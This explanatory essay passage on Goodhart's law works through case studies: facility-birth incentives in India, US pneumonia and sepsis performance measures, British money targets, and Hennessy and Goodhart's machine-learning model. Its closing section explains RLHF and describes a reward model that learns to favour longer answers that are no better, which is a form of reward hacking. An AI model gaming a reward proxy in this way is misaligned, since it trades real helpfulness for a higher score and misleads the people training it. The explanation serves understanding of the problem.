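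The records could easily have misled them, as a later analysis shows. Semrau, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Does adherence to evidence-based practices during childbirth prevent perinatal mortality?*, pooled 3,274 observed births from coached and uncoached facilities. Each additional practice was associated with 22% lower odds that a baby born alive would die within a week. Coaching had added at least three practices per birth, so if this link were entirely causal, coaching should have more than halved the odds (0.78³ is about 0.47). A trial of this size would almost certainly have detected that reduction.

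Part of the link between the practices and survival exists because a baby's condition affects what staff do. Among babies whom staff weighed, 21 in 1,000 died, compared with 62 in 1,000 of those they did not weigh. Staff generally don't weigh a baby who is dying, and weighing itself doesn't save babies. Well-run facilities may also carry out more of the practices and handle emergencies better, which would make good management a common cause.

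Semrau and colleagues reject the conclusion that the practices are useless, and they are probably right, since good evidence supports most of the practices. But taking a woman's blood pressure helps only if someone acts on a dangerous reading. Coaching increased blood pressure checks but not the use of magnesium sulfate, a drug that prevents and treats seizures in women with dangerously high blood pressure. Staff gave it in only seven of the 3,274 observed births. A bag and mask for helping a newborn to breathe was ready at 96% of births, but the observers did not assess how well anyone used it. Staff washed or disinfected their hands and wore gloves at only 15% of births, though half of these facilities had received coaching.

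The trial targeted a step closer to survival than giving birth in a clinic, but other necessary steps were still missing. The coaches provided no clinical training, and the programme supplied no drugs or extra staff. The observed facilities had one or two birth attendants per shift and were on average 33 kilometres from a district hospital. They referred only 2% of the women or babies observed. More coaching of the same kind would probably not have been enough. Barnhart, Spiegelman and colleagues (2020), in *Coaching Intensity, Adherence to Essential Birth Practices, and Health Outcomes*, found that staff followed more of the practices after more frequent visits, but mothers and babies did no better. Process targets for American hospitals carry the same risk, because staff can complete a recorded step without taking the steps that should follow it.

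### Where facility births seem to have helped

Uttar Pradesh is an unusually hard place to save newborns, and it would be unfair to judge the whole scheme by it. Coffey's figures show how differently the states fared, even among those that offered the larger payment:

| | Facility births, 2005–06 | Facility births, 2015–16 | Newborn deaths per 1,000, 2005–06 | Newborn deaths per 1,000, 2015–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
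| Odisha | 36% | 86% | 45 | 28 |
| Assam | 23% | 71% | 46 | 33 |
| Madhya Pradesh | 26% | 81% | 45 | 37 |
| Bihar | 20% | 64% | 40 | 37 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 21% | 68% | 48 | 45 |

Coffey also compared babies born in facilities with babies born at home in the same village or neighbourhood, adjusting for the mother's age and education, the family's wealth and other differences. Outside Uttar Pradesh and Bihar, babies born in facilities were less likely to die, by about 7 in 1,000. In the central states of Madhya Pradesh and Chhattisgarh, the difference was 13 in 1,000. In Uttar Pradesh, babies born in facilities were more likely to die, by 4 in 1,000 (standard error 2.8). That increase could be chance, but the result is clearly worse than elsewhere. The estimate for Bihar is too imprecise to show whether facilities there helped.

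These are still comparisons between women who chose different places to give birth. But they fit the idea that giving birth in a facility saves lives where the care is good enough, and that the scheme worked in some places even though its average effect doesn't show it.

The scheme also raised births in public facilities more among disadvantaged women than among others. Powell-Jackson and colleagues estimate that full coverage raised them by 22 percentage points among women with no schooling and by 18 points among the rest. The effect was also larger for poorer households. But Lim and colleagues found that the poorest and least educated women were slightly less likely to take part than women with middle levels of wealth and education. *Strengths, Weaknesses, Opportunities, and Challenges of Conditional Cash Transfers*, a recent review, still lists late payment among the scheme's problems.

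For a family that would have used a public facility anyway, the cash covered a bill that might otherwise have put them in debt, which helped them even if it changed nothing about the birth. Women in districts with high coverage were also about 7 percentage points more likely to breastfeed within an hour of birth, perhaps because staff advised them to. But the share of women who were pregnant in a given year rose by almost one percentage point, from about 8.6%. Powell-Jackson and colleagues think women were probably having children closer together, which carries its own risks.

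The best defence of the scheme may be that good care in a clinic can't help a woman who stays at home. The main evaluations cover births up to 2008, when facilities had had little time to adjust to the scheme. In 2017, the government began LaQshya, a programme to improve equipment, clinical standards and respectful treatment in labour rooms, according to *Bridging Gaps in Maternal Care*. *Essential newborn care practices in selected public health facilities* reports that newborn deaths in Uttar Pradesh fell from 45 per 1,000 in 2015–16 to 36 in 2019–20. Nobody has shown how much of that fall came from better care, but it was three times as large as the fall over the previous decade, when facility births rose much faster.

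## A four-hour deadline for pneumonia antibiotics

From 2004, to prevent deaths, American hospitals published the percentage of their pneumonia patients who got a first dose of antibiotics within four hours of arrival. Staff could raise the percentage by working faster, but also by giving antibiotics before they knew whether a patient had pneumonia. The measure had this flaw even though antibiotics can cure bacterial pneumonia, which makes rewarding hospitals for giving them promptly look safer than paying women to give birth in clinics that may be unable to help them.

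### The case for speed

*Timing of antibiotic administration and outcomes for Medicare patients* (Houck, Bratzler and colleagues, 2004) examined whether treatment within four hours would be better than treatment within eight, which official guidance already called for. It used the records of a random national sample of 18,209 patients over 65 who entered hospital with pneumonia in 1998–99. All had Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. The main analysis covered the 13,771 who had not received antibiotics before they arrived.

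Among patients who got antibiotics within four hours, 11.6% died within 30 days, compared with 12.7% of those who waited longer. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, early treatment was associated with 15% lower odds of death (95% confidence interval 5% to 24%). Patients treated early also went home 0.4 days sooner on average, though they were just as likely to be readmitted within 30 days. Houck and colleagues concluded that treatment within four hours can prevent deaths.

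A 15% reduction in the odds of death corresponds to a risk about 1.7 percentage points lower. Medicare patients had more than 600,000 pneumonia admissions a year. In Houck's sample, 61% of patients got antibiotics within four hours. By late 2006 the figure was about 79%, according to *Antibiotic timeframe now six hours*. If earlier antibiotics caused the whole difference in risk, an increase of that size would save about 1,800 lives a year.

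The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, defines the measure in *Initial Antibiotic Received Within 4 Hours of Hospital Arrival*. This official definition also cites an earlier Medicare study by Meehan and colleagues, which found a similar benefit from treatment within eight hours, and notes that several small studies did not consistently find a benefit. One of these, by Silber and colleagues, found no significant difference in deaths among 409 patients, according to BestBETs' *Timing of antibiotic administration in community-acquired pneumonia*. But a study that small would probably miss a difference of one or two percentage points.

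### Who waits and who dies

A patient with a cough, a fever and a shadow on the chest X-ray usually gets antibiotics quickly. Someone who arrives confused, with no cough or fever, may wait for hours while doctors consider other illnesses. If such patients are also frailer, more of them will die no matter how soon treatment starts. Unclear symptoms would then create a correlation between delay and death, much as motivation created one between attendance and grades.

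Suppose that 800 of 1,000 pneumonia patients have clear symptoms, and 11% of them die. The other 200 have unclear symptoms, and 15% of them die. Suppose also that the timing of treatment doesn't affect anyone's risk of death. If staff treat 70% of the clear cases within four hours but only 30% of the unclear ones, 11.4% of the patients treated early die, compared with 12.5% of the rest. The gap is 1.1 percentage points, the same as in Houck's raw figures.

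Adjusting for severity doesn't solve this problem, because a severity score doesn't record how hard the diagnosis was. The adjustment made the benefit look larger. The raw figures imply odds of death only about 10% lower with early treatment, probably because staff hurried to treat the patients who looked most ill, which a severity score can correct for. *Timing of Antibiotics in ICU Pneumonia* (Yayan and Rasche, 2026) adjusted only for age and sex and found that early treatment in intensive care was associated with more deaths. If timing had no effect, the death rate among unclear cases in the example would have to be about 17% to produce Houck's adjusted gap.

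That is plausible, but the example may exaggerate how long unclear cases wait. In a 2006 study summarised by HealthDay, Metersky and colleagues judged that 22% of their pneumonia patients had symptoms unclear enough to delay treatment, but 13 of those 19 patients still got antibiotics within four hours. The deadline's true benefit for people with pneumonia could be anywhere from zero to roughly what Houck and colleagues estimated.

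### What the score counted

Hospitals at first reported their scores voluntarily, and participation was disappointing. Congress then tied Medicare payments to reporting, according to *Improving Quality of Care During Inpatient Hospital Stays* (2011), published by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. A 2003 law cut the annual increase in payments by 0.4 percentage points for hospitals that did not report, and a 2005 law raised the penalty to 2 points. Participation reached 99%. Neither law penalised low scores, although some hospitals had joined a pilot programme that paid for good ones.

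Publishing the scores alone put pressure on hospitals. Robert Wachter, a hospital physician in San Francisco who recounts the measure's history in the Society of Hospital Medicine's *Door to Antibiotics Time in Pneumonia* (2008), was surprised that public scores changed behaviour so much when there was almost no evidence that patients read them. He attributes this to shame and pride. HCPLive reports that a consortium of university hospitals aimed for 90% on measures like this one. According to Today's Hospitalist's *A reality check for a widely-used performance measure* (2006), Metersky thought 75–80% was realistic and that expecting 100% would lead to inappropriate treatment.

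The scoring method made this worse because it penalised delay but not unnecessary treatment. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the score covered patients who left hospital with a diagnosis of pneumonia, whether or not anyone had established the diagnosis at admission. Suppose ten patients arrive, each with a 30% chance of having pneumonia. If a doctor gives them all antibiotics straight away, about three turn out to have pneumonia and count as successes. The other seven have taken a drug they didn't need, but the score excludes them because they leave with a different diagnosis. If the doctor waits five hours for test results, the same three patients count as failures.

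It also gave credit for any antibiotic, including one that guidelines did not recommend for pneumonia, although separate measures covered the choice of drug.

### Diagnosis before and after the deadline

Two studies compared patients admitted with a diagnosis of pneumonia before and after the four-hour target. *Misdiagnosis of community-acquired pneumonia and inappropriate utilization of antibiotics* (Kanwar, Brar and colleagues, 2007) compared patients from the first six months of 2003 with patients from the same months of 2005. *Antibiotic timing and errors in diagnosing pneumonia* (Welker, Huston and McCue, 2008) compared 255 patients from when the target was eight hours with 293 from after it changed to four.

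| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Kanwar: admissions for pneumonia | 199 | 319 |
| Kanwar: antibiotics within four hours | 53.8% | 65.8% |
| Kanwar: nothing abnormal on the X-ray | 20.6% | 28.5% |
| Kanwar: pneumonia still the final diagnosis | 75.9% | 58.9% |
| Welker: discharging doctor agreed with the diagnosis | 74.5% | 66.9% |
| Welker: average time to antibiotics | 167 minutes | 158 minutes |

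In Kanwar's study, the number of patients whose final diagnosis was pneumonia rose from about 151 to 188, while the number with a different final diagnosis rose from about 48 to 131. More than two thirds of the extra patients admitted for pneumonia therefore turned out to have something else. Patients also received more antibiotics on average. Kanwar and colleagues found no significant change in deaths, but 518 patients are far too few to detect a benefit of the size Houck and colleagues expected.

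Welker and colleagues found that diagnosis became less accurate, while treatment did not become noticeably faster. The average patient was already getting antibiotics in under three hours. The odds that a patient met fixed criteria for pneumonia at admission fell by 39%, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The admission diagnosis also agreed less often with the discharging doctor's, but that drop was only borderline significant.

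Unnecessary antibiotics can cause side effects, encourage resistant bacteria, and lead to *C. difficile*, a dangerous bowel infection. O'Reilly (2008) reports that one study linked a *C. difficile* outbreak to overuse of antibiotics under the deadline.

National data were more reassuring. *Reporting Hospitals' Antibiotic Timing in Pneumonia* (2009) analysed 13,042 emergency visits by adults with respiratory symptoms between 2001 and 2005. Doctors diagnosed pneumonia in 10% of these visits before public reporting and 11% afterwards, and gave antibiotics in 34% before and 35% afterwards. Both differences could easily be due to chance. Patients with respiratory symptoms did not see a doctor sooner at the expense of other patients. Hospitals with high scores had shorter waits for everyone, which suggests that some of them got their scores by working faster.

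These findings conflict with the hospital studies less than they seem to. The survey did not check whether diagnoses were correct. It represents about eight million visits a year, so a rise of half a percentage point in pneumonia diagnoses, too small for the survey to detect, would mean 40,000 extra diagnoses a year. Wachter's claim that thousands of patients received antibiotics for heart failure and other illnesses that antibiotics don't treat could therefore still be true. The survey also could not identify hospitals whose pay depended on the score. In the pilot programme that paid for good scores, higher-scoring hospitals gave more antibiotics to patients with heart failure, asthma and chronic lung disease. The deadline probably led to overtreatment at some hospitals, but the national data make a large general increase unlikely.

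### From four hours to six, and then to none

*Public Reporting of Antibiotic Timing in Patients with Pneumonia* (2008), by Wachter and three colleagues, describes what went wrong with the deadline. In his own summary, Wachter says officials adopted it without testing it in hospitals or consulting the emergency doctors who would have to meet it. Many of the people who proposed and endorsed the deadline had also conducted the studies behind it. Wachter suspects that specialists on the committee underestimated how hard pneumonia is to diagnose, because they usually see patients whose diagnosis is already obvious.

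Houck and colleagues also studied only patients who had pneumonia, so they could compare early and late treatment without counting the people who would get antibiotics by mistake. But a deadline applies to everyone who might have pneumonia. Even if earlier treatment saves the lives of those who have it, the deadline's overall effect also depends on how many people without pneumonia receive antibiotics and how much the drugs harm them.

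The four-hour deadline stayed in use after its faults were known. In April 2007, the National Quality Forum, which endorses health care measures, withdrew its support for four hours and endorsed six, partly because of the unintended consequences, according to Poyer (2008) in *Change in Composition of the National Inpatient Hospital Quality Pneumonia Measure Set*. But CMS had already written the four-hour measure into its payment rules and could retire it only for patients discharged from January 2009 onward. *Joint Commission retires 4 out of 6 measures* (2011) reports that the six-hour version lasted until the end of 2011.

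Officials also began leaving patients out of the measure if their records showed an uncertain diagnosis. This may have done more good than the two extra hours, because doctors who weren't sure could now wait for test results without lowering the hospital's score, as long as they recorded their doubts.

### The same question for sepsis

In 2015, CMS introduced a broader measure called SEP-1 for sepsis, a reaction to infection that kills more than 350,000 Americans a year. SEP-1 requires broad-spectrum antibiotics within three hours, blood cultures, rapid IV fluids, and drugs to raise blood pressure if fluids aren't enough (OR Manager, 2025). Some steps apply only to the sickest patients, and a hospital gets credit for a patient only if staff complete every step that applies.

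At first, hospitals only had to report their SEP-1 results. In August 2023, CMS announced that it would add SEP-1 to the Hospital Value-Based Purchasing Program, which bases part of a hospital's Medicare payment on its performance. The change took effect in fiscal year 2026, according to *SEP-1 does not affect mortality, study suggests* in Becker's Hospital Review.

The evidence that SEP-1 reduces deaths is weak. *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance* (Ford, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 17 studies, none of them randomised. Twelve compared patients who received all the required care with patients who did not, and five of these found fewer deaths with full care in at least some patients. The remaining five studies compared periods before and after hospitals adopted SEP-1. Only one of them found a benefit, and it did not account for the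 possibility that deaths were already falling.

Three studies in the review illustrate how much the findings depend on the adjustments. Townsend and colleagues studied Medicare patients nationwide, Baghdadi and colleagues studied patients at four hospitals, and Rhee and colleagues studied patients at seven.

| | Deaths with full care | Deaths without full care | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
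| Townsend | 21.7% | 30.3% | 4.1 to 5.7 points lower with full care |
| Baghdadi | 16.6% | 19.5% | 0.1 points lower (could be chance) |
| Rhee | 11.0% | 18.4% | 26% lower odds (could be chance) |

Rhee and colleagues adjusted for vague symptoms, but none of the studies that found a benefit did. Ford and colleagues cite evidence that sepsis patients with vague symptoms die more often, even after accounting for delays in care. Doctors are also less likely to complete every step when they aren't sure that a patient has sepsis. As with pneumonia, vague symptoms can therefore link incomplete care to death even if the missed steps didn't cause it.

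Townsend and colleagues reply that adjusting for vague symptoms is unnecessary because the SEP-1 clock starts only once a doctor has recorded a suspicion of infection. This is better than starting the clock when the patient arrives. But staff reviewing the records disagree about the starting time in almost two thirds of cases, and a doctor who only half suspects sepsis may still withhold some of the treatment.

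Another difficulty is that the sickest patients need more steps, so staff have more chances to miss one, and an incomplete record partly reflects how ill the patient was. Ford and colleagues consider Townsend's study the best evidence for SEP-1, but point out that patients with incomplete care were much more likely to have septic shock, in which blood pressure falls dangerously low. Among patients with shock, 38% of those who got full care died, compared with 35% of those who did not, and the difference disappeared after adjustment. If full care cut deaths by four to six percentage points overall, we would expect some benefit in this group.

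Comparisons over time avoid some of these problems, because patients differ less from year to year than between those who received complete care and those who didn't. In another study, of 117,510 patients at 114 hospitals, Rhee and colleagues found that 20.3% of patients died before SEP-1 and 20.4% afterwards. Barbash and colleagues found that the death rate at 11 hospitals was within 0.1 percentage points of the rate expected from the earlier trend, although staff were ordering more of the required tests and treatments. Neither result rules out a useful benefit. Barbash's estimate could be wrong by about one percentage point in either direction, which is a large margin when only about 4% of the patients died.

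Supporters of SEP-1, including several medical societies and patient groups, say it has made staff more aware of sepsis and improved results. They can also cite an earlier review, summarised in NEJM Journal Watch, which found that patients who received similar packages of care were more likely to survive. But that review relied on observational studies with a moderate to high risk of bias. Prompt antibiotics probably help some patients, although in eight of the 42 studies reviewed in *Timing of antibiotic initiation in sepsis and neutropenic fever*, the link between timing and deaths held only for particular delays or groups of patients.

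CIDRAP's *Study casts more doubt on benefits of CMS sepsis bundle* describes a further study of SEP-1 in 2025. Patients whose care did not meet the measure were older and had more other illnesses and more complicated symptoms. After the researchers adjusted for these differences, meeting the measure was no longer associated with fewer deaths.

The Infectious Diseases Society of America and five other organisations recommended in 2023 that CMS retire SEP-1 and judge hospitals on outcomes instead. CMS has kept it so far. The Quality Reporting Center's *Summary of FY 2026 Final Rule Program Changes* (2026) lists the four measures that CMS dropped from hospital reporting, and SEP-1 is not among them. CMS has also been developing a measure of deaths within 30 days, which would be much closer to the goal. But hospitals could lower their death rates by diagnosing sepsis in more patients with mild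 infections, so it would still depend on how doctors handle unclear cases.

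## British money targets and the origin of Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart worked at the Bank of England in the early 1970s, when British officials hoped to restrain inflation by controlling the quantity of money. The goal was low inflation, and the metric was M3, which consists of the public's notes and coins plus UK residents' deposits in UK banks. A later version, £M3, leaves out deposits in foreign currencies.

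The plan needed M3 to have a stable relation with national income in current prices, which rises with inflation as well as output, and with interest rates, which the Bank could influence. Both relations seemed to hold by the end of the 1960s, according to *Setting monetary objectives* (Fforde, 1982), a history by an adviser to the Bank's Governor. Economists by then had several years of detailed statistics, which suggested that moderate changes in interest rates could control M3. Lionel Price, a Bank economist, concluded that equations describing such relations explained the past well enough to be "a useful guide for monetary policy", according to Hacche's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*.

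The equations encouraged the Bank to abolish its direct limits on bank lending, since interest rates could apparently serve the same purpose. It did so in 1971, and the main banks stopped jointly setting the interest rates they paid and charged. Banks then competed for large deposits to fund whatever their customers wanted to borrow. In 1973, M3 grew by 28%, while M1, a narrower measure made up of cash and current accounts, grew by less than 6%.

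Some of the new deposits did not reflect any change in economic activity. Overdraft rates moved more slowly than rates on large deposits, so a company could sometimes borrow £1 million from its bank at 12% and deposit it at 13%. The company gained £10,000 a year and M3 rose by £1 million, although nobody had bought anything. Fforde writes that equations based on the statistics of the 1960s "proved useless" after the reforms.

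### What Goodhart wrote

Goodhart discussed this experience at a monetary economics conference in Sydney in July 1975, and the Reserve Bank of Australia published the papers the following year. The abstract of the reprint, Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, describes the attempt to run the new system as "troublesome and at times unhappy" and uses it to illustrate more general themes. One of these was his law, which holds that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", in the wording that Goodhart (2006) repeats. According to Radix UK's *Big data*, he has since described the law as "a throwaway line in a speech".

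The regularity Goodhart had in mind was the relation between money, income and interest rates. It was observed in years when the Bank limited lending directly and did not use M3 to guide policy. Once the Bank relied on the relation and changed its methods accordingly, banks and their customers behaved differently, and the old figures no longer predicted how much money people would hold. The government first published a target for M3 in July 1976, so Goodhart's remark predates the targets now used to illustrate it.

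### The corset

In December 1973 the Bank of England returned to direct control with a scheme soon nicknamed "the corset". Its 1982 review, *The supplementary special deposits scheme*, explains the rules. The scheme set a permitted growth rate for each bank's interest-bearing deposits. A bank that exceeded this rate had to place money with the Bank of England at no interest. From November 1974, the required deposit was 5% of the first three percentage points of excess, 25% of the next two and 50% of anything beyond that. The scheme operated three times, the last from June 1978 to June 1980.

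The top rate was severe. Suppose a bank already far above its limit takes a further deposit of £100 at 15% interest. It must hand over £50, which leaves £50 to lend, but it owes the depositor £15 a year on the full £100. It would therefore have to charge the borrower 30% just to cover the interest.

There was a much cheaper way to provide the same credit. Suppose a bank has lent £100 to a manufacturer, using a £100 deposit from an insurance company. To escape the penalty, the bank arranges the following exchange:

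1. The manufacturer writes a bill, which is a promise to pay £100 in three months, and the bank guarantees it for a fee.
2. The insurance company withdraws its deposit and buys the bill.
3. The manufacturer uses the money to repay its loan.

Leaving aside interest and fees, the position changes like this:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's debt | £100 to the bank | £100 to the insurance company |
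| Insurance company's asset | £100 deposit | £100 bill with the bank's guarantee |
| Loan on the bank's balance sheet | £100 | £0 |
| Deposit counted in £M3 | £100 | £0 |

The manufacturer still has its £100 of credit. The insurance company has an asset that is easy to sell and about as safe as the deposit. The bank still bears the risk that the manufacturer won't pay, but the guarantee does not count as a deposit. £M3 has fallen by £100, but everyone has as much reason to spend as before.

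Bank bills held outside the banks, known as the "bill leak", grew from £150 million in early 1978 to nearly £2,700 million in the second quarter of 1980. Growth figures in Hansard (1986), the parliamentary record, imply that £M3 was about £56 billion in May 1979. At their peak, the bills were therefore 4% to 5% of £M3, about the width of the government's target range. This share slightly overstates the concealed money, because foreigners held some of the bills, and £M3 would not have counted their deposits.

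The authorities and the City could both see the bill leak in published figures, and the City calculated its own adjusted £M3. The Bank could have brought the bills under the corset, but it argued that this would only have moved the business somewhere harder to measure, such as direct lending between companies. Banks also learned to prepare for the corset. In the year before the third one, which they expected, their interest-bearing deposits grew by 21% while £M3 grew by 14%, apparently because a bank that started from a higher base could grow further without a penalty. The Bank responded by backdating the base.

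The corset had some real effect. Banks bid less aggressively for large deposits, and borrowing money to redeposit it became less profitable. This made £M3 a better measure by removing deposits that had never meant much, although the bills were distorting it at the same time.

### The end of the corset

In October 1979 the government finished abolishing exchange controls, which had restricted the movement of money abroad. A British company could now deposit sterling with a bank in another country and borrow it back there, where the corset did not apply. The Governor asked British banks not to exploit this, but he had no such influence over foreign banks, and the corset ended in June 1980.

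£M3 then grew by more than 5% in the month to mid-July, and by more than 7% in three months. The authorities had expected a smaller rise as hidden business returned to the banks. In that first month the bill leak fell by £1,000 million while private deposits rose by £3,000 million, so the unwinding of the bills could explain about a third of the rise. Officials could not tell how much of the rest was other business coming back and how much was new growth in money, which they needed to know to set interest rates.

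### Targets, outcomes and inflation

The jump came just after Margaret Thatcher's government had made slower £M3 growth central to its plan for bringing down inflation. Its *Medium-Term Financial Strategy*, published in March 1980, set out to reduce that growth from a range of 7–11% in the first year to about 6% by 1983–84.

*Monetary Targeting* (Argy, Brennan and Stevens, 1989) compared monetary targets with outcomes in nine countries. The table sets its British figures beside retail price inflation. The inflation figures come from Hansard (1982), the October 1986 lecture *Financial change and broad money* by Robin Leigh-Pemberton, Governor of the Bank of England, and, for 1983 to 1985, *Monetary Targeting*.

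| Target period starting in | Target for £M3 growth | Actual growth | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 7–11% | 20.0% | 21.9% (May 1980) |
| 1981 | 6–10% | 14.6% | 12% (January 1982) |
| 1982 | 8–12% | 9.8% | below 10% (April 1982) |
| 1983 | 7–11% | 10.0% | about 5% |
| 1984 | 6–10% | 12.3% | about 5% |
| 1985 | 5–9% | 13.6% | about 5% |
| 1986 | 11–15% | 20.7% | about 3% (October 1986) |

The government missed five of these seven targets but largely achieved its goal of lowering inflation, which fell by almost 19 percentage points.

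Even the two successes were partly the result of adjustments. The government had raised the range for 1982 above its original plan. It also sold more bonds than it needed to cover its deficit, a practice called overfunding. When a pension fund pays for a government bond out of its bank account, the deposit disappears and £M3 falls. The Bank of England made up the resulting shortage of cash by buying companies' bills, so bank lending could continue. Argy and colleagues attribute the reasonable control over £M3 in 1982 and 1983 to overfunding.

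They date the end of the £M3 target to October 1986, when Leigh-Pemberton publicly asked whether a target for broad money still served a purpose. The March 1987 Budget made the change formal by setting no broad money target for the coming year, as a minister later confirmed in Hansard (1987). The government kept a target for M0, which consists mainly of notes and coins.

It is hard to say how much the targets contributed to lower inflation. Interest rates reached 17% in November 1979, the pound rose and the economy went into a steep recession, all of which would lower inflation. Inflation fell in other countries too, and oil became cheaper. Fforde thinks the targets were vital at the start, because they signalled a break with the past and spared ministers from announcing how much unemployment they would accept. But from July 1980 the authorities cut interest rates three times while £M3 was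 growing faster than the target allowed. Keeping to the target would have made a severe recession worse.

### Why the relation broke down

The corset is the clearest evidence that control itself changed behaviour, because companies and banks had little other reason to move so much business into bills and back again. But the distortion was too small and too brief to explain £M3's behaviour over the whole decade. £M3 was still exceeding its targets in 1985 and 1986, five years after the corset ended.

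Leigh-Pemberton blamed most of the later trouble on financial change. He described the trouble in terms of velocity, which is national income divided by the stock of money. Velocity had risen for most of the period from the war to 1979. After 1980, the velocity of broad money fell by an average of 4% a year. At that rate, a 10% rise in money goes with a rise of less than 6% in income, so a money target based on the old trend would be far too strict.

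He had plausible explanations for the fall. Banks had entered the mortgage market, and household debt rose from about 40% of annual income to almost 70%. Deposits had also become more attractive to hold. In 1980, 71% of deposits at the large London banks were in accounts that paid no interest or needed seven days' notice, and by 1985 only 41% were. People who hold more money because it pays better interest are not necessarily about to spend it.

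Taylor, in *Financial Innovation, Inflation and the Stability of the Demand for Broad Money*, supports this explanation. He estimated an equation for £M3 that included the interest rate on new high-interest chequing accounts, and it forecast 1981 to 1985 well. His results suggest that officials had left out a variable, not that the relation had collapsed. However, Leigh-Pemberton found that almost all of the fall in the velocity of £M3 came from companies and financial institutions rather than households, and he said that the main effect of the new accounts was still to come. Taylor's variable may have worked because it rose as the terms on deposits in general improved.

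Canada's experience also suggests that new products could have broken the relation without a control like the corset. The Bank of Canada targeted M1 and controlled it through interest rates. It kept M1 within or below its target range every year from 1976, but inflation was still around 10% in 1979–82. Then banks began to offer chequing accounts with daily interest, customers moved their money out of M1, and the Bank gave up its target in 1982. The Bank's control may still have contributed, because high interest rates give people more reason to move money out of accounts that pay no interest.

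A more basic objection is that money had never driven income in the way the targets assumed. When firms and households want to spend more, they borrow more, and banks create deposits when they lend. Income and money then rise together because spending affects both. In 1980 £M3 even grew quickly while output fell, contrary to what the target assumed, because the recession increased the government's deficit and companies kept borrowing from the banks.

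In *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987*, Hotson (2010), who was a junior economist at the Bank, recalls that its most robust equation for money predicted the demand for banknotes from consumer spending. The Bank used it to tell its printing works how many notes to print. The equation kept working because spending caused the demand for notes, and nobody was trying to reduce spending by printing fewer of them.

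Hotson also disputes that the targets rested on a statistical regularity. In 1977 two of his colleagues reported internally that they could find no simple equation for M3, and he argues that the real purpose of the targets was to restrain government spending. Leigh-Pemberton, however, said that officials had chosen the targets because they believed money and income were predictably related. In Fforde's account, which lies between these two, the relation had already failed once, but newer research that allowed for the 1971 reforms encouraged the government to keep £M3 in 1979.

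Different explanations therefore fit different years. The breakdown after 1971 is closest to what Goodhart described, because confidence in the equations helped to bring about the reforms that made them fail. The corset distorted £M3 from 1978 to 1980. After that, financial change probably caused most of the damage, and would have caused much of it even without a target. The fall in inflation shows that high interest rates can lower inflation, but not that they did so by reducing the quantity of money.

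### The Lucas critique

The American economist Robert Lucas published a related argument in 1976. He pointed out that people's decisions depend on what they expect the government to do. An equation estimated under one policy reflects the expectations people had under it, so it may be wrong under a different policy.

For example, suppose interest rates have usually gone up for only a few weeks at a time. Companies borrow as planned despite the increases, so interest rates hardly affect borrowing in the records. The government then promises to keep rates high until inflation falls. Companies now expect years of expensive loans and cancel their plans, so borrowing drops much more than the old equation predicts. The companies are responding to the new policy as they understand it, and nobody has tried to manipulate a metric.

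Lucas's argument explains why a relation should change and suggests modelling the aims and constraints that stay the same when policy changes. Goodhart's law is a looser observation about what happens when officials try to exploit a regularity, and it also applies to the officials' own behaviour. *goodharts law* (2018), a blog post that appears to reproduce Goodhart's own account, says that authorities want to show they have met their targets, so they may change their own behaviour or overlook manipulation by the people they regulate. Overfunding is close to an example of this. The post adds that Goodhart's law spread widely partly because it seemed simpler than the Lucas critique.

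### Goodhart's later model

Almost fifty years after the Sydney conference, Goodhart returned to the problem with the economist Christopher Hennessy in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023). The paper studies a formula that predicts something about people from their measured characteristics. The formula is fitted to data that nobody has manipulated, but once it is in use, people spend money or effort to change their characteristics and get a more favorable prediction.

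A simplified version shows how the bias arises. Suppose the prediction is β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the characteristics and the slopes β₁ and β₂ are their weights. Raising a characteristic by m costs a person cm²/2, where a larger c makes manipulation more expensive, and each extra unit of the prediction is worth 1. The person raises x₁ until a further increase would cost as much as it gains, which gives m = β₁/c. This adds β₁²/c to the prediction. Both characteristics together add

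(β₁² + β₂²)/c

so the bias is proportional to the sum of the squared slopes. A single slope of 2 produces a bias of 4/c, while two slopes of 1 produce only 2/c. Heavy reliance on one metric is therefore especially easy to exploit.

Statisticians normally use ridge regression, which penalises a formula for the sum of its squared slopes, to stop the formula from fitting accidents in the data. Hennessy and Goodhart show that the same penalty makes sense as a defence against manipulation when the costs of manipulation are quadratic, as they are here. If those costs rise extremely steeply instead, the appropriate penalty approaches that of the lasso, another common method, which penalises the sum of the slopes' absolute sizes.

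Neither standard penalty is right if the cost of changing a characteristic depends on the percentage change. If that cost is quadratic, someone who starts with twice as much of the characteristic can add four times as much for the same slope, so the bias differs from person to person.

A prediction rule can still predict well once it is in use if its designer knows what it costs people to manipulate their data. In *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) test each candidate set of slopes on data altered as people would alter them if those slopes were in force. The designer then chooses the slopes that predict best on the manipulated data, rather than those that best fit the unmanipulated data.

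The method requires knowing the costs, which is difficult. The Bank of England would have needed to know how cheaply a company could replace a loan with a bill, and to revise its estimate in October 1979, when depositing money abroad suddenly became easier. Even when the costs are known, the method protects the accuracy of the prediction but not the goal.

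## Answer length and style in AI training

Companies that train AI chatbots face a version of the problem Hennessy and Goodhart studied, because they fit a formula to past data and then reward whatever scores well on it. They want helpful and truthful answers, but for most questions no program can check whether an answer is good, so they train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. The reward model's score is the metric for the goal of good answers.

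The usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps:

1. A language model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these comparisons.
2. The developers train the reward model to give each answer a score, so that the answers people picked tend to score higher. The predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)), where a and b are the scores. A lead of one point means a 73% chance, and a lead of two points means 88%.
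3. The language model answers new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and the training program adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps it from drifting too far from its original behaviour.

Developers can also leave the language model unchanged, have it write n answers and keep the one with the highest score. This is best-of-n sampling, a form of selection.

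Step 2 favours any feature that helps predict people's choices, whether or not people chose the answer because of it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of length. Being informative makes an answer both better and longer, so a reward model may learn to score answers by length. Selecting for high scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

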